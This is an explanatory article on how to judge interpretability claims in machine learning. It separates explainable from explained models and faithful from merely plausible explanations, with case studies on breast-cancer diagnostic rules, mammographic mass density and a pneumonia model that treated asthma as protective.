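# Explainable and explained models: how to tell whether an interpretability claim has been tested against domain knowledge

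## What makes a model explained and not just explainable

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. A learning algorithm might adjust the function using the records of several thousand patients until it separates the ill from the healthy reasonably well, and doctors can then use it on new patients. Some models are short enough to read on a page. Others, such as neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic, can contain millions of adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to follow. Interpretability research (also called explainable AI, or XAI) tries to make both kinds understandable. Researchers either choose a readable kind of model from the start or apply a separate method to a finished model to produce a post hoc explanation.

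A model can be intelligible without being right about the world, and it is easy to run the two together. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, separate them with the help of a rule that has three conditions:

If x1 > 5 and x2 < 7 and x3 > 10, then the case belongs to class 1.

Suppose that x1, x2 and x3 are measurements a specialist takes every day, and that the rule does well on the training data, on validation data and on an independent test set. The specialist can read the rule and apply it to the next patient with a pencil. She may still have no idea why it works, because nothing she knows about causes in her field leads from those three measurements to that class. Science has often been in this position (Kepler's laws of planetary motion came before any theory that accounted for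 them), so it is no disgrace to the rule. It is a different position from knowing why, though, and Kovalerchuk and colleagues give the two positions different names:

- A model is explained if a domain expert accepts it on two grounds together: empirical evidence that it is accurate enough, and knowledge, theory or reasoning from beyond the dataset.
- A model is explainable if a domain expert understands it and knows how to apply it to new cases, but does not yet accept it as consistent with domain knowledge, or as causal.
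- A model is quasi-explainable if the statements that explain it contain terms foreign to the domain.

The usual foreign terms are data science terms such as distances, weights and hidden layers, which mean nothing to a cardiologist. An explanation that relies on them is a quasi-explanation. Kovalerchuk and colleagues also offer a shorter definition, under which a model is explainable if its presentation uses only domain terms. Once an expert accepts the model, it is explained but no longer explainable under the longer definition, and both under the shorter one. This difference matters little, because "explainable" is the weaker claim under either definition, and a paper that shows a model is explainable has not yet shown that it is explained.

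The most important phrase in these definitions is "beyond the dataset". A test set usually comes from the same clinics and record-keeping as the training data, so it repeats any misleading patterns in them. For example, a model that predicts heart disease from grey hair will be right fairly often on both sets, because ageing causes grey hair and raises the risk of heart disease. This is confounding, a misleading association between two things that arises because something else affects both. Measuring accuracy again on the same records won't reveal the problem, but doctors can recognise it because they know independently of the records that hair colour does not affect the heart.

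Domain knowledge may also be too coarse to settle the matter. A doctor is sure that high blood pressure is relevant to heart trouble, and much less sure at which number "high" begins. She might therefore endorse the direction of a condition like x1 > 5 and have no opinion about the 5. (An earlier project on breast cancer met this difficulty by comparing learned rules with a radiologist's own, which used words like "large" where the learned ones had thresholds.)

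### Weights that change with the units

Textbooks often call linear models interpretable. These models multiply each attribute by a weight, add up the products and assign the case to class 1 if the total passes a threshold. People then treat the attribute with the largest weight as the most important. Kovalerchuk and colleagues reject this reading for most real data. Medical records, for example, mix blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature, and the sum of a pressure and a temperature has no medical meaning. Even adding two blood pressures does not obviously make sense, since systolic pressure is the pressure while the heart pumps and diastolic pressure is the pressure while it rests between beats.

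Their example is a model that classifies objects by length and mass. If the weights are 0.1 per decimetre and 0.2 per kilogram, the weight on mass is twice the weight on length. When the same lengths are recorded in metres, the weight on length must become 1.0 per metre to keep the totals the same, because a metre is ten decimetres. The weight on mass remains 0.2 per kilogram.

| | Length in decimetres | Length in metres |
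|---|---|---|
| Weight on length | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weight on mass | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total for an object of 2 m and 5 kg | 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 | 1.0 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 |
| Seemingly more important | Mass, by a factor of 2 | Length, by a factor of 5 |

Every object keeps its total and its class, so the model is the same, but the "more important" attribute has changed. Kovalerchuk and colleagues show this geometrically, using a boundary line on a plot with length on the horizontal axis and mass on the vertical axis. At 45 degrees the two attributes seem equally important, while a steeper line favours length and a flatter one favours mass. With the weights above, the line is at about 27 degrees when length is in decimetres and about 79 degrees when it is in metres.

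This rules out using the weights to rank unlike attributes, but not every use of them. In both versions, an extra decimetre adds as much to the total as an extra half-kilogram, and an expert could judge whether that equivalence is believable for the objects in question. Data scientists usually rescale each attribute by its spread in the data, which makes the ranking independent of the units but dependent on the sample. With the same model, length will look more important in a warehouse where lengths vary widely than in one where they are uniform.

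Kovalerchuk and colleagues propose replacing the slanted boundary with a staircase. Each step becomes a logical rule in ordinary units, such as "if the length is between these two values and the mass is between those two, the object belongs to class 1." The full set of rules may be very long, but nobody has to read all of it. Software can generate the rule that covers the case at hand, and a user can draw validation cases at random and judge whether their rules make sense.

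After the conversion, lengths are in metres, masses are in kilograms, and the two are never added together. But the conversion doesn't settle which attribute matters more. Suppose a step is 10 metres long and 50 kilograms tall. Whether the model is more sensitive to length or to mass depends on how large a difference in each is negligible, which a domain expert has to decide by setting what Kovalerchuk and colleagues call insensitivity units. If the units are 2 metres and 5 kilograms, the step spans 5 units of length and 10 of mass, so the model is more sensitive to length. If they are 2 metres and 25 kilograms, it spans 5 and 2, and the conclusion reverses. A staircase also only approximates a slanted line, so objects that fall in the small triangles between them may get one class from the rules and the other from the model. The conversion's inventors describe the result as an explainable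 model, and no domain expert has accepted it at this stage.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Those small triangles are a mild case of a serious problem, that an explanation may fail to describe the model it is about. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on programs that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

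It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. One can train a second program on explanations written by people and have it write a justification for each of the model's outputs. The justifications will sound right because the training rewarded that, but nothing ties them to the model's computation. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Rizzo et al. (2025), in a paper on biomedical explanations, mention an image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation based on the snow would be faithful, but nobody would accept it as an account of what makes a dog a husky.

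It follows that asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test whether it describes the model's reasoning. Checking whether it helps them doesn't test this either, though that is less obvious. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that comes with a heat map marking the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most. The map marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with these maps, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though every map would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

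Tests of faithfulness therefore have to exclude human opinion. In an erasure test, one of several that Jacovi and Goldberg survey, the researcher deletes the words that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes, or deletes the lowest-ranked words and checks whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests in every case, because an explanation simplifies and so will be wrong about some inputs. They would like researchers to report how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks.

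A plausible interpretation of a model can last for years before anyone tests it properly. Many language models compute attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the next stage of the calculation. Researchers widely took a high weight to mean that the word mattered to the output, but Rizzo et al. report that later work disproved this. In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg expressed only doubt about that interpretation, but they already argued that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. Plausibility may still go together in practice with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the two for explanations that language models write, although the sample was small and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility.

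A model can be called explained only if its explanation is faithful. When an expert checks an unfaithful explanation against what she knows, her approval applies to the explanation and not to the model. The three-condition rule avoids this problem because the rule is the model. But faithfulness is not enough, since even a perfectly faithful explanation of the husky classifier would describe a model that has learned about snow.

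### Counting violated constraints

The definition so far treats "explained" as a yes-or-no verdict. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, instead compare models by degree. Building on work by Martens and Baesens, they call one model more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by the user's prior knowledge. A model must respect hard constraints and should preferably respect soft ones. A typical constraint is monotonicity. For instance, a bank might require that the predicted risk of default never fall as a borrower's debts rise.

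They distinguish justifiability from comprehensibility, which they measure by the number of mistakes a person makes when applying the model to new cases. For example, a model might predict that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply it without error, so it is highly comprehensible, but it agrees with nothing known about the weather. In the vocabulary of Kovalerchuk and colleagues, comprehensibility measures the first half of being explainable, and justifiability measures part of being explained.

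A constraint count is useful because a model can do badly on it. Experts who write down their constraints before seeing the model create a test it can fail, which simply approving the finished model does not do. However, the count depends on the quality of the list. A field with little theory will supply a short list, and nearly every model will pass. A plain count also treats trivial and serious violations alike unless someone weights them, and those weights must then be justified.

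People can prefer one explanation to another even when both agree fully with prior knowledge. Fürnkranz and colleagues call an explanation "plausible" if users are likely to accept it, and their examples are rules that predict which cities have a high quality of living. One rule picks cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics. Another picks cities with at least one music recording and at least 22 companies or organisations to their name. Both are compatible with what people know, but users in an earlier study by Paulheim rated rules like the first highly and rules like the second poorly. In experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues, 390 people recruited online gave nearly 3,000 judgements, mostly by choosing the more plausible of two rules, one shorter and one longer. Shorter rules had no advantage, and in two of the four subject areas people preferred the longer ones. The participants were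 deliberately not experts, so the result does not carry over directly to specialists. But if acceptance can vary with the length of a rule, it seems an imprecise way to judge an explanation on its own.

### Potential and true explanations

Philosophers of science made a similar distinction long before machine learning. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and statements of particular circumstances, and whose conclusion describes the thing to explain. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury column first drops, then rises. This follows from the laws of thermal expansion and the fact that the glass warms before the mercury does.

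They set four conditions for a sound explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the derivation needs, be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation, and be true. An argument with the right logical form is a potential explanation, whether or not its premises are true. They considered requiring strong confirmation instead of truth but decided against it, because an account that the evidence first favoured and later refuted would then have been a correct explanation until it was refuted. People ordinarily say that such an account was never correct.

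In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel called an explanation true if its premises are true, and more or less strongly confirmed according to how well a given body of evidence supports them. He called it potential if it has the form of an explanation but its premises may be false. His example of a potential explanation is the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Chemists have since rejected the theory, but it still counts as a potential explanation of certain facts about combustion.

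An explainable model has roughly the standing of a potential explanation, which would account for the cases if what it states held generally. An explained model is closer to Hempel's middle grade than to a true explanation, because an expert accepts it on the evidence and theory of the day and may withdraw her acceptance when they change.

Hempel also discusses a test that suits learned rules well, which is whether a generalization supports what-if statements. (He credits the point to the philosopher Nelson Goodman.) A law about the expansion of gases does, but the sentence "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" does not. Even if it is true without exception, it gives no reason to think that some other man would be bald if he belonged to the board. A rule that holds for every case in a dataset might be a law or an accidental pattern, and we often can't tell which from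 the dataset alone.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, makes a related argument about neural networks. She argues that the understanding we can get from a model is limited by uncertainty about the link between the model and the phenomenon, rather than by the model's complexity or opacity. Until evidence reduces that uncertainty, we have only an account of how the phenomenon could possibly come about. If she is right, much effort to make models less opaque addresses the lesser obstacle to understanding.

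### The same words with other meanings

Papers define transparency, interpretability and explainability differently. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, distinguish transparency, where the designer can describe and motivate how the method works, from interpretability, where people can make sense of the fitted model. They reserve "explainability" for a further stage, where interpretations are combined with contextual information from domain knowledge that is relevant to the goal of the analysis. Interpretations become an explanation only with this information, so an algorithm usually cannot produce an explanation by itself. They also distinguish algorithmic explanations, which concern why a model gave the output it did, from scientific ones. *Towards a Collective Agenda on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis* (2021)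 adds that the same interpretation can lead to different explanations when researchers connect it with different domain knowledge. *Machine Learning for Multi-messenger Probes of New Physics and Cosmology*, a physics review from April 2026, still uses the three terms.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (June 2026), the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler proposed definitions close to these. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and whether one can understand at least approximately how it works inside and produces its output. Explainability concerns the model's scientific content, and whether one can map this interpretation onto what the field already knows. Explainability requires some interpretability, because one has to identify a component or behaviour of the model before connecting it with physics,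 but a little may be enough. For example, nobody can follow every step of an extremely long quantum calculation, but physicists can check how its result behaves in limits they understand.

| | An informed person can follow the model | The model connects with domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Kovalerchuk and colleagues | explainable | explained |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | comprehensible | justifiable |
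| Roscher and colleagues | interpretable | explainable |
| Gambhir and colleagues | interpretable | explainable |

So a physicist's "explainable" is close to what Kovalerchuk and colleagues call "explained", and a reader who misses this will mistake a strong claim for a weak one or the reverse. The terms still differ, because Gambhir and colleagues define "explainable" as an ability to make the connection, while "explained" means that an expert has made it and accepted the outcome. Gambhir and colleagues also don't require domain vocabulary for a model to be "interpretable", so a model could be interpretable in that sense and offer only quasi-explanations.

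The two groups seem to disagree directly about linear models. Gambhir and colleagues say simple ones may be both interpretable and explainable, because their parameters have meaning and relate easily to the output. The units example suggests that each group is right about some models. The constant in Newton's law of gravity has units that make the equation balance, and physicists can read it as the strength of gravity, but the weights in a diagnostic score add up to a total that has no name outside the model.

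### Difficulties with expert acceptance

An expert's acceptance is imperfect evidence for the stronger claim, because experts make mistakes and disagree with each other. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that many scientific debates are between theories that all fit existing knowledge but appeal to different groups of people. Acceptance by one specialist, who may well be a co-author of the paper, is therefore weak support. Acceptance by several independent specialists is stronger, especially if the researchers include some deliberately meaningless explanations as negative controls, to check whether the specialists will reject anything.

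Some fields have little theory to compare a model against. Cosmologists rely on formulas for how density varies within halos of dark matter, the invisible material that surrounds galaxies. Gambhir and colleagues point out that cosmologists understand how the parameters of these formulas change the curve but cannot explain why it has the shape it does. The same goes for the parameters of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. A strict definition of "explained" therefore excludes much respectable physics. That seems acceptable so long as nobody treats "not explained" as a reason to reject a model. In such fields, though, comparison with existing theory provides little evidence, so the evidence has to come mainly from new experiments.

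The hardest problem is that a correct new finding may conflict with what experts believe. Gambhir and colleagues imagine giving data on gravity to a program that searches for formulas and getting back Newton's expression for gravitational energy, −GMm/r, with an unexpected extra term, α/r³. A physicist of Newton's day could attribute the extra term to the way the program favors simple formulas, trust the model less, or conclude that the theory of gravity is incomplete. General relativity later introduced a term of that form for orbiting bodies. An expert who insisted on agreement with existing theory would have rejected the term, and scoring the model by the number of constraints it violated would have penalized it.

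Gambhir and colleagues note that if a model relies on the features everyone expected, this confirms only that it is consistent with expectations, not that it is correct. They warn of confirmation bias in both directions, since people can rationalize accepting a familiar result or rejecting an awkward one. They propose deciding beforehand which results would count as a model failure, as a bug, or as a discovery, much as experimenters hide their data from themselves until they have finalized the analysis.

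That advice suggests a better use of the criterion, which is to examine how an expert came to accept a model. It is usually possible to find this out, and it can be strong evidence, whereas her acceptance alone is weak evidence.

### Five questions for any claim

1. In what terms does the explanation describe the model? If weights, distances or layers appear in it, it is a quasi-explanation until somebody translates it, and the translation then needs checking too.
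2. Does it describe the model faithfully? A short rule that is itself the model does so automatically. A post hoc explanation needs a test, such as erasure, that does not depend on whether people like it.
3. What knowledge from outside the data did anyone compare it with? Accuracy on held-out cases does not qualify. Established theory does, and so do causal relations, independent measurements and experiments, though they vary a good deal in strength.
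4. Could the comparison have failed? If the expert could have found a story to fit any result, her agreement carries no information. Constraints that she wrote down in advance make failure possible, as do negative controls. So does a prospective test, meaning a new experiment or data collection that researchers design to confirm or refute a prediction the explanation has already supplied.
5. Who accepted it, and on what grounds? An author's remark that the important features "make sense" is one kind of answer. A specialist with no stake in the model, who can name the mechanism or the measurement that persuaded her, is another.

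## Breast cancer rules compared with a radiologist's own rules

When Kovalerchuk and colleagues distinguished explainable from explained models, they cited one of their older projects, on breast cancer calcifications. These are specks of calcium that appear white on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). Most are harmless, but some clusters are an early sign of cancer. A radiologist judges from the number, shape and arrangement of the specks whether the patient needs a biopsy.

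Kovalerchuk, Vityaev and Ruiz (2000), in *Consistent knowledge discovery in medical diagnosis*, wanted a computer to offer a second opinion on such cases without contradicting what was already known. They compared rules that software had extracted from data, rules that an experienced radiologist used, and a database of cases with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists. They aimed to find and remove any contradictions between these. The radiologist was one of the three authors, James Ruiz of the Woman's Hospital in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. In a 2001 chapter, *Consistent and complete data and “expert” mining in medicine*, they also asked that the rules be complete, meaning that they classify as many combinations of signs as possible.

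### Questioning the radiologist

Instead of asking Ruiz to state his rules, the team asked for his verdict on a series of imaginary cases and worked out which rules would produce those verdicts (Kovalerchuk, Triantaphyllou and colleagues, 1996, *Interactive Learning of Monotone Boolean Functions*). Each case consisted of 11 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the calcifications were markedly irregular in shape. That allows 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, which is too many to ask one person about individually.

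Most of the questions are unnecessary if the verdicts are monotone, meaning that adding a suspicious sign never makes a case less suspicious. A "yes" for one combination then also applies to any combination made by adding signs to it, and a "no" applies to any made by removing signs. The team explained this assumption to Ruiz, who was comfortable with it. *The Reliability Issue of Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Kovalerchuk, Triantaphyllou and colleagues, 2000) calls it "rather natural" in this field.

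For example, three of the attributes in the interview concern the amount of calcification: a large number per square centimetre, a large volume, and a large total number. These attributes have eight possible combinations, and Ruiz had to judge four of them.

| Large number per cm² | Large volume | Large total | Suspicious? | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | yes | Question 1 |
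| yes | yes | no | yes | follows from question 1 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | follows from question 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | follows from question 1 |
| yes | no | no | no | Question 2 |
| no | no | no | no | follows from question 2 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | Question 3 |
| no | no | yes | no | Question 4 |

These verdicts follow the rule that the amount is suspicious if the volume is large, or if both the number per square centimetre and the total are large.

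Four questions was a fairly lucky result. Had Ruiz's rule been "at least two of the three signs", the team would have needed six, because none of the three single-sign cases and none of the three two-sign cases would have followed from another answer. Six is also the most that three attributes can ever require. A theorem that the mathematician Hansel published in 1966 gives the maximum for n attributes, if one chooses the questions well, as

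C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. For three attributes this is 3 + 3 = 6. For eleven it is 462 + 462 = 924, which is still far too many for an interview.

A hierarchy made the interview practical. Ruiz said that the three attributes above could be summed up in one judgement about amount, and five others in one judgement about shape and density. That left five things to combine at the top level: amount, shape and density, whether the calcifications are oriented along the milk ducts, the comparison with an earlier mammogram, and any associated findings. The hierarchy alone reduces the number of questions from 2,048 to 32 + 32 + 8 = 72, and with monotonicity the team needed 13 + 12 + 4 = 29.

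The hierarchy therefore contributed more than the assumption that gave the method its name, and the hierarchy is also the stronger assumption. It implies that once the shape and density of the calcifications count as suspicious, it doesn't matter whether one sign or all five made them so. A mistaken answer would also cause errors elsewhere, since each answer can determine the result for several other combinations.

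The team asked about two decisions, whether a case called for a biopsy (or short-term follow-up) and whether it was highly suspicious for cancer. The second decision took only 13 more questions because the lower-level judgements were the same, which makes 42 in total. Anything highly suspicious also needs a biopsy, and by exploiting this the team could bring the total down to 36. The whole conversation took no more than an hour. These are the rules that came out of it:

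- Shape and density are suspicious if the calcifications are markedly irregular or vary markedly in shape, or if their density, variation in density and variation in size are all marked.
- A biopsy is necessary if any two of amount, shape and density, and comparison with the earlier mammogram are suspicious. Ductal orientation or associated findings are each enough alone.
- A case is highly suspicious if amount and shape and density are both suspicious, or if there is ductal orientation. Associated findings are enough only in combination with one of the other signs.

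### Rules from 156 confirmed cases

In *Prototype Internet consultation system for radiologists*, Kovalerchuk, Ruiz and colleagues (1998) derived the second set of rules from data on 156 cases, 77 malignant and 79 benign, described with the same 11 features and two more. Vityaev, Kovalerchuk and colleagues (2011) explain in *Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition* that the software starts with a general rule, adds a condition only if it raises the rule's conditional probability, and stops when no further condition does. This probability is the share of cases matching the rule that have the predicted diagnosis. A statistical test then checks that each condition contributes more than chance would, usually at the 0.05 level, which a useless condition would pass about one time in twenty.

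The team assessed the rules with a round-robin test, in which the software diagnoses each case using what it has learned from the others. The rules can leave a case undiagnosed, and this happened more often as the team raised the required probability. The counts below are sums of the 1998 results.

| Minimum conditional probability | Rules | Cases diagnosed, of 156 | Correct | Reported accuracy | Cancers called benign |
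|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 44 | 139 | 114 | 82% | 9 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 120 | 109 | 90% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 91 | 88 | 96.6% | 3 |

The 96.6% is less impressive than it looks because the 18 rules gave no answer for about two in five cases. The three remaining errors are false alarms in the text of the 1998 paper but missed cancers in its results table, which would be much worse. A neural network the team trained for comparison got every training case right but only 66% in the round-robin test. Because the network had to diagnose all 156 cases, the fairest comparison is the number of correct diagnoses, which was 103 for the network and 114 for the full set of 44 rules. In their 2011 account of the study, Vityaev and colleagues give slightly different case counts and an accuracy of 86%.

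Ruiz then looked at rules from the data. The team published his comments on three of them.

| Rule | Accuracy on test cases | Ruiz's comment |
|---|---|---|
| If the total number is over 30, the volume is over 5 cm³ and density is moderate, then malignant | 100% | It "might have promise", but he would call it "risky" |
| If variation in shape is marked, the number per cm² is between 10 and 20 and irregularity in shape is moderate, then malignant | 100% | "I would trust this rule" |
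| If variation in size is moderate, variation in shape is mild and irregularity in shape is mild, then benign | 92.86% | "I would trust this rule" |

The radiologist trusted two rules and doubted one. Neither the 1998 paper nor the 2011 one gives an example of a rule that he rejected, so they show only that he could hesitate. He doubted a rule with a perfect record but trusted one with a worse record, so he was evidently drawing on something besides the accuracy figures. There was also a statistical reason to doubt the benign rule that he trusted. Its condition on irregularity had a significance value of 0.0878, which misses the 0.05 level, although the text describes the rule as significant at that level.

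Ruiz's comment on the first rule fits his earlier answers better than his comment on the second does. In the first rule, a large volume makes the amount suspicious, but moderate density is not enough to make shape and density suspicious. By his own rules, these three signs alone would not justify even a biopsy, which fits well with his calling the rule "risky". In the second rule, marked variation in shape makes shape and density suspicious, but the number per square centimetre cannot make the amount suspicious without a large total. Ruiz had said in the interview that a case in which only shape and density were suspicious did not need a biopsy, yet he trusted this rule, which calls such a case malignant.

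Perhaps the radiologist pictured a typical patient, who would have other signs as well. The learned rule leaves those signs unspecified, whereas the interview question explicitly excluded them. Either way, his interview rules were a stricter test than his comments, because he had to judge every combination in advance.

Ruiz's approval shows that the rules were intelligible to a specialist and broadly compatible with how one specialist works. By the definition in the 2020 survey, that moves the rules part of the way from explainable to explained. But it is weak evidence that the rules are true, because Ruiz helped to write the papers, supplied one of the two sets of rules being compared and judged the other, and all the accuracy figures come from the same 156 cases.

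### Mass density and an independent set of biopsies

A group at the University of Wisconsin also began with learned rules and a radiologist to read them, but then collected new data. Woods, Oliphant and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of Results from Knowledge Discovery*, studied 62,219 abnormalities from mammograms at a Milwaukee medical centre, which they had matched with the state cancer registry. Only 510 were malignant. For each malignant abnormality, their software considered 10,000 possible rules and kept the one with the highest score, which was the number of malignant cases the rule matched, minus the number of benign cases it matched, minus the number of conditions in it. This produced 80 different rules.

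A radiologist read all 80 rules and picked out those of potential interest. Most of the conditions in the rules were already known signs of cancer, such as a mass with spiculated (spiky) margins. But 19 of the rules also included high density, meaning the mass looks whiter on the mammogram than an equal volume of normal breast tissue. One of these covered masses with high density and spiculated margins on mammograms that doctors had ordered for diagnosis rather than screening. It matched 79 abnormalities, 58 of them malignant. Of all high-density abnormalities, 18% were malignant, compared with 0.8% in the whole dataset.

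Radiologists disagreed about whether density mattered. Some had long asserted that dense masses were more likely to be malignant. Only one earlier study, of 91 lesions, had tested this directly, and it concluded that density was hard to assess consistently and contributed less than people thought. Ferreira and Dutra list several specialists from the early 1990s who considered density a less reliable sign, because some cancers have low density and because shape and margins are more informative. If Woods and colleagues had asked an expert whether the density rules made sense, the answer would have depended on the expert.

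They instead used data from a different hospital and a later period. From 706 consecutive biopsies of breast masses between 2005 and 2007, they took the 180 solid, non-calcified masses whose density a radiologist had recorded before the biopsy. The biopsy results therefore could not have influenced the radiologists' descriptions.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| High density | 51 | 30 |
| Equal or low density | 20 | 79 |

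The odds of cancer were 51 to 30 for high-density masses and 20 to 79 for the rest, an odds ratio of about 6.7. This could be due to confounding, since dense masses might also tend to have other suspicious features. Woods and colleagues therefore fitted a model that also included the patient's age and whether the mass had an irregular shape or spiculated margins. The adjusted odds ratio was 6.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 17.6. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, but density seems to provide information beyond those other features.

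The density link could have failed this test, but the test covered only one condition, not the 80 rules or any particular rule among them. It also included only masses that someone had considered worrying enough to biopsy, and Woods and colleagues point out that both hospitals serve the same region.

A follow-up, *The mammographic density of a mass is a significant predictor* (2011), extended the set to 348 masses from the same period, including the original 180. A radiologist who did not know the biopsy results reassessed all of them. Of the masses rated as high density, 70.2% were malignant, compared with 22.3% of the others. But the new ratings agreed only moderately with the original ones, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The older complaint that density is hard to judge consistently was therefore partly right, even though density helps predict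 cancer. Two doctors who apply the same density rule to the same mammogram may get different answers.

New data and expert judgement guard against different mistakes. A pattern that arose by chance in one dataset will usually disappear in the next, however sensible it sounds to a radiologist. A confounded pattern, like the one between grey hair and heart disease, may well reappear in new data, so recognising it takes outside knowledge. For mass density, the biopsies largely rule out chance, but they do not show why dense masses are more often malignant. Woods and colleagues suggest that combining mammography records with biopsy results could help find the physical cause.

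## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project wanted to predict which people with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those people to hospital and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was confounded and the opposite of what doctors would expect, and a hospital that followed the rule might have sent some very vulnerable people home.

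Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, attribute the rule to good care. They write that asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The researchers could have corrected the neural networks on this point, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they dropped the networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt treatment, and the networks had learned to predict a lower risk for pregnant patients. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

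The project found the asthma error in readable models and only inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, instead attribute the error to a black-box model.

### One curve for each attribute

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM has a separate curve for each attribute. To assess a patient, one finds the height of each curve at that patient's value and adds the heights together. Caruana and colleagues also allowed some pairs of attributes to have a joint effect, and called the result a GA2M:

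log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline shared by all patients, fⱼ is the curve for attribute xⱼ, and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of the pair xᵢ and xⱼ. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The age curve is at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those 85 and above. This difference of 0.6 gives the older patients about 1.8 times the odds of dying, other things being equal. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

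Unlike weights, the heights of these curves don't depend on the units of measurement. If a hospital switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the numbers on the horizontal axis of the temperature curve change, but the curve's height for any given patient stays the same.

The dataset describes 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. It has 46 attributes, including age, asthma, blood tests and X-ray findings. Caruana and colleagues fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

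| Model | Readable? | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | no | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (also many trees) | no | 0.849 |
| GAM | yes | 0.854 |
| GA2M | yes | 0.858 |

The neural networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the GA2M roughly matched them. It has 56 terms (46 single attributes and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs), few enough for a doctor to review in an afternoon. The asthma term lowers the predicted risk.

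### How good care can reverse a risk

If the explanation from intensive care is right, asthma affects the chance of death in two ways. It directly makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads doctors to treat the patient sooner and more intensively, which makes death less likely. A dataset that doesn't record treatment shows only the combined effect.

The second path can outweigh the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 asthma patients receive intensive care, compared with 1,000 of 10,000 other patients.

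| Care | Deaths with asthma | Deaths without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 54 of 900 (6%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Ordinary | 18 of 100 (18%) | 1,080 of 9,000 (12%) |
| All patients | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) | 1,120 of 10,000 (11.2%) |

Asthma raises the death rate by 50% at either level of care, yet asthma patients die less often overall because most of them received the better care. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If a hospital relied on the bottom row and gave all 1,000 asthma patients ordinary care, 180 would die instead of 72.

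Unlike in this example, doctors in a real hospital also send the sickest patients to intensive care, so treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even when the treatment helps. To isolate the effect of asthma, one would need to know both which treatment each patient received and how ill the patient was when doctors chose it.

People often call this confounding by treatment, but treatment is a step on the way from asthma to survival, unlike ageing in the grey-hair example. The bottom row correctly shows how asthma patients fare under the care they now receive. The project was meant to find out how they would fare at home, and accurate predictions under current care can't show that. To use the model to decide whether a patient can be treated at home, doctors need to know what caused the pattern.

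### The term in the model and the pattern in the data

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that the model contains a term that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, that this term reflects a real pattern among the patients, and that treatment caused the pattern.

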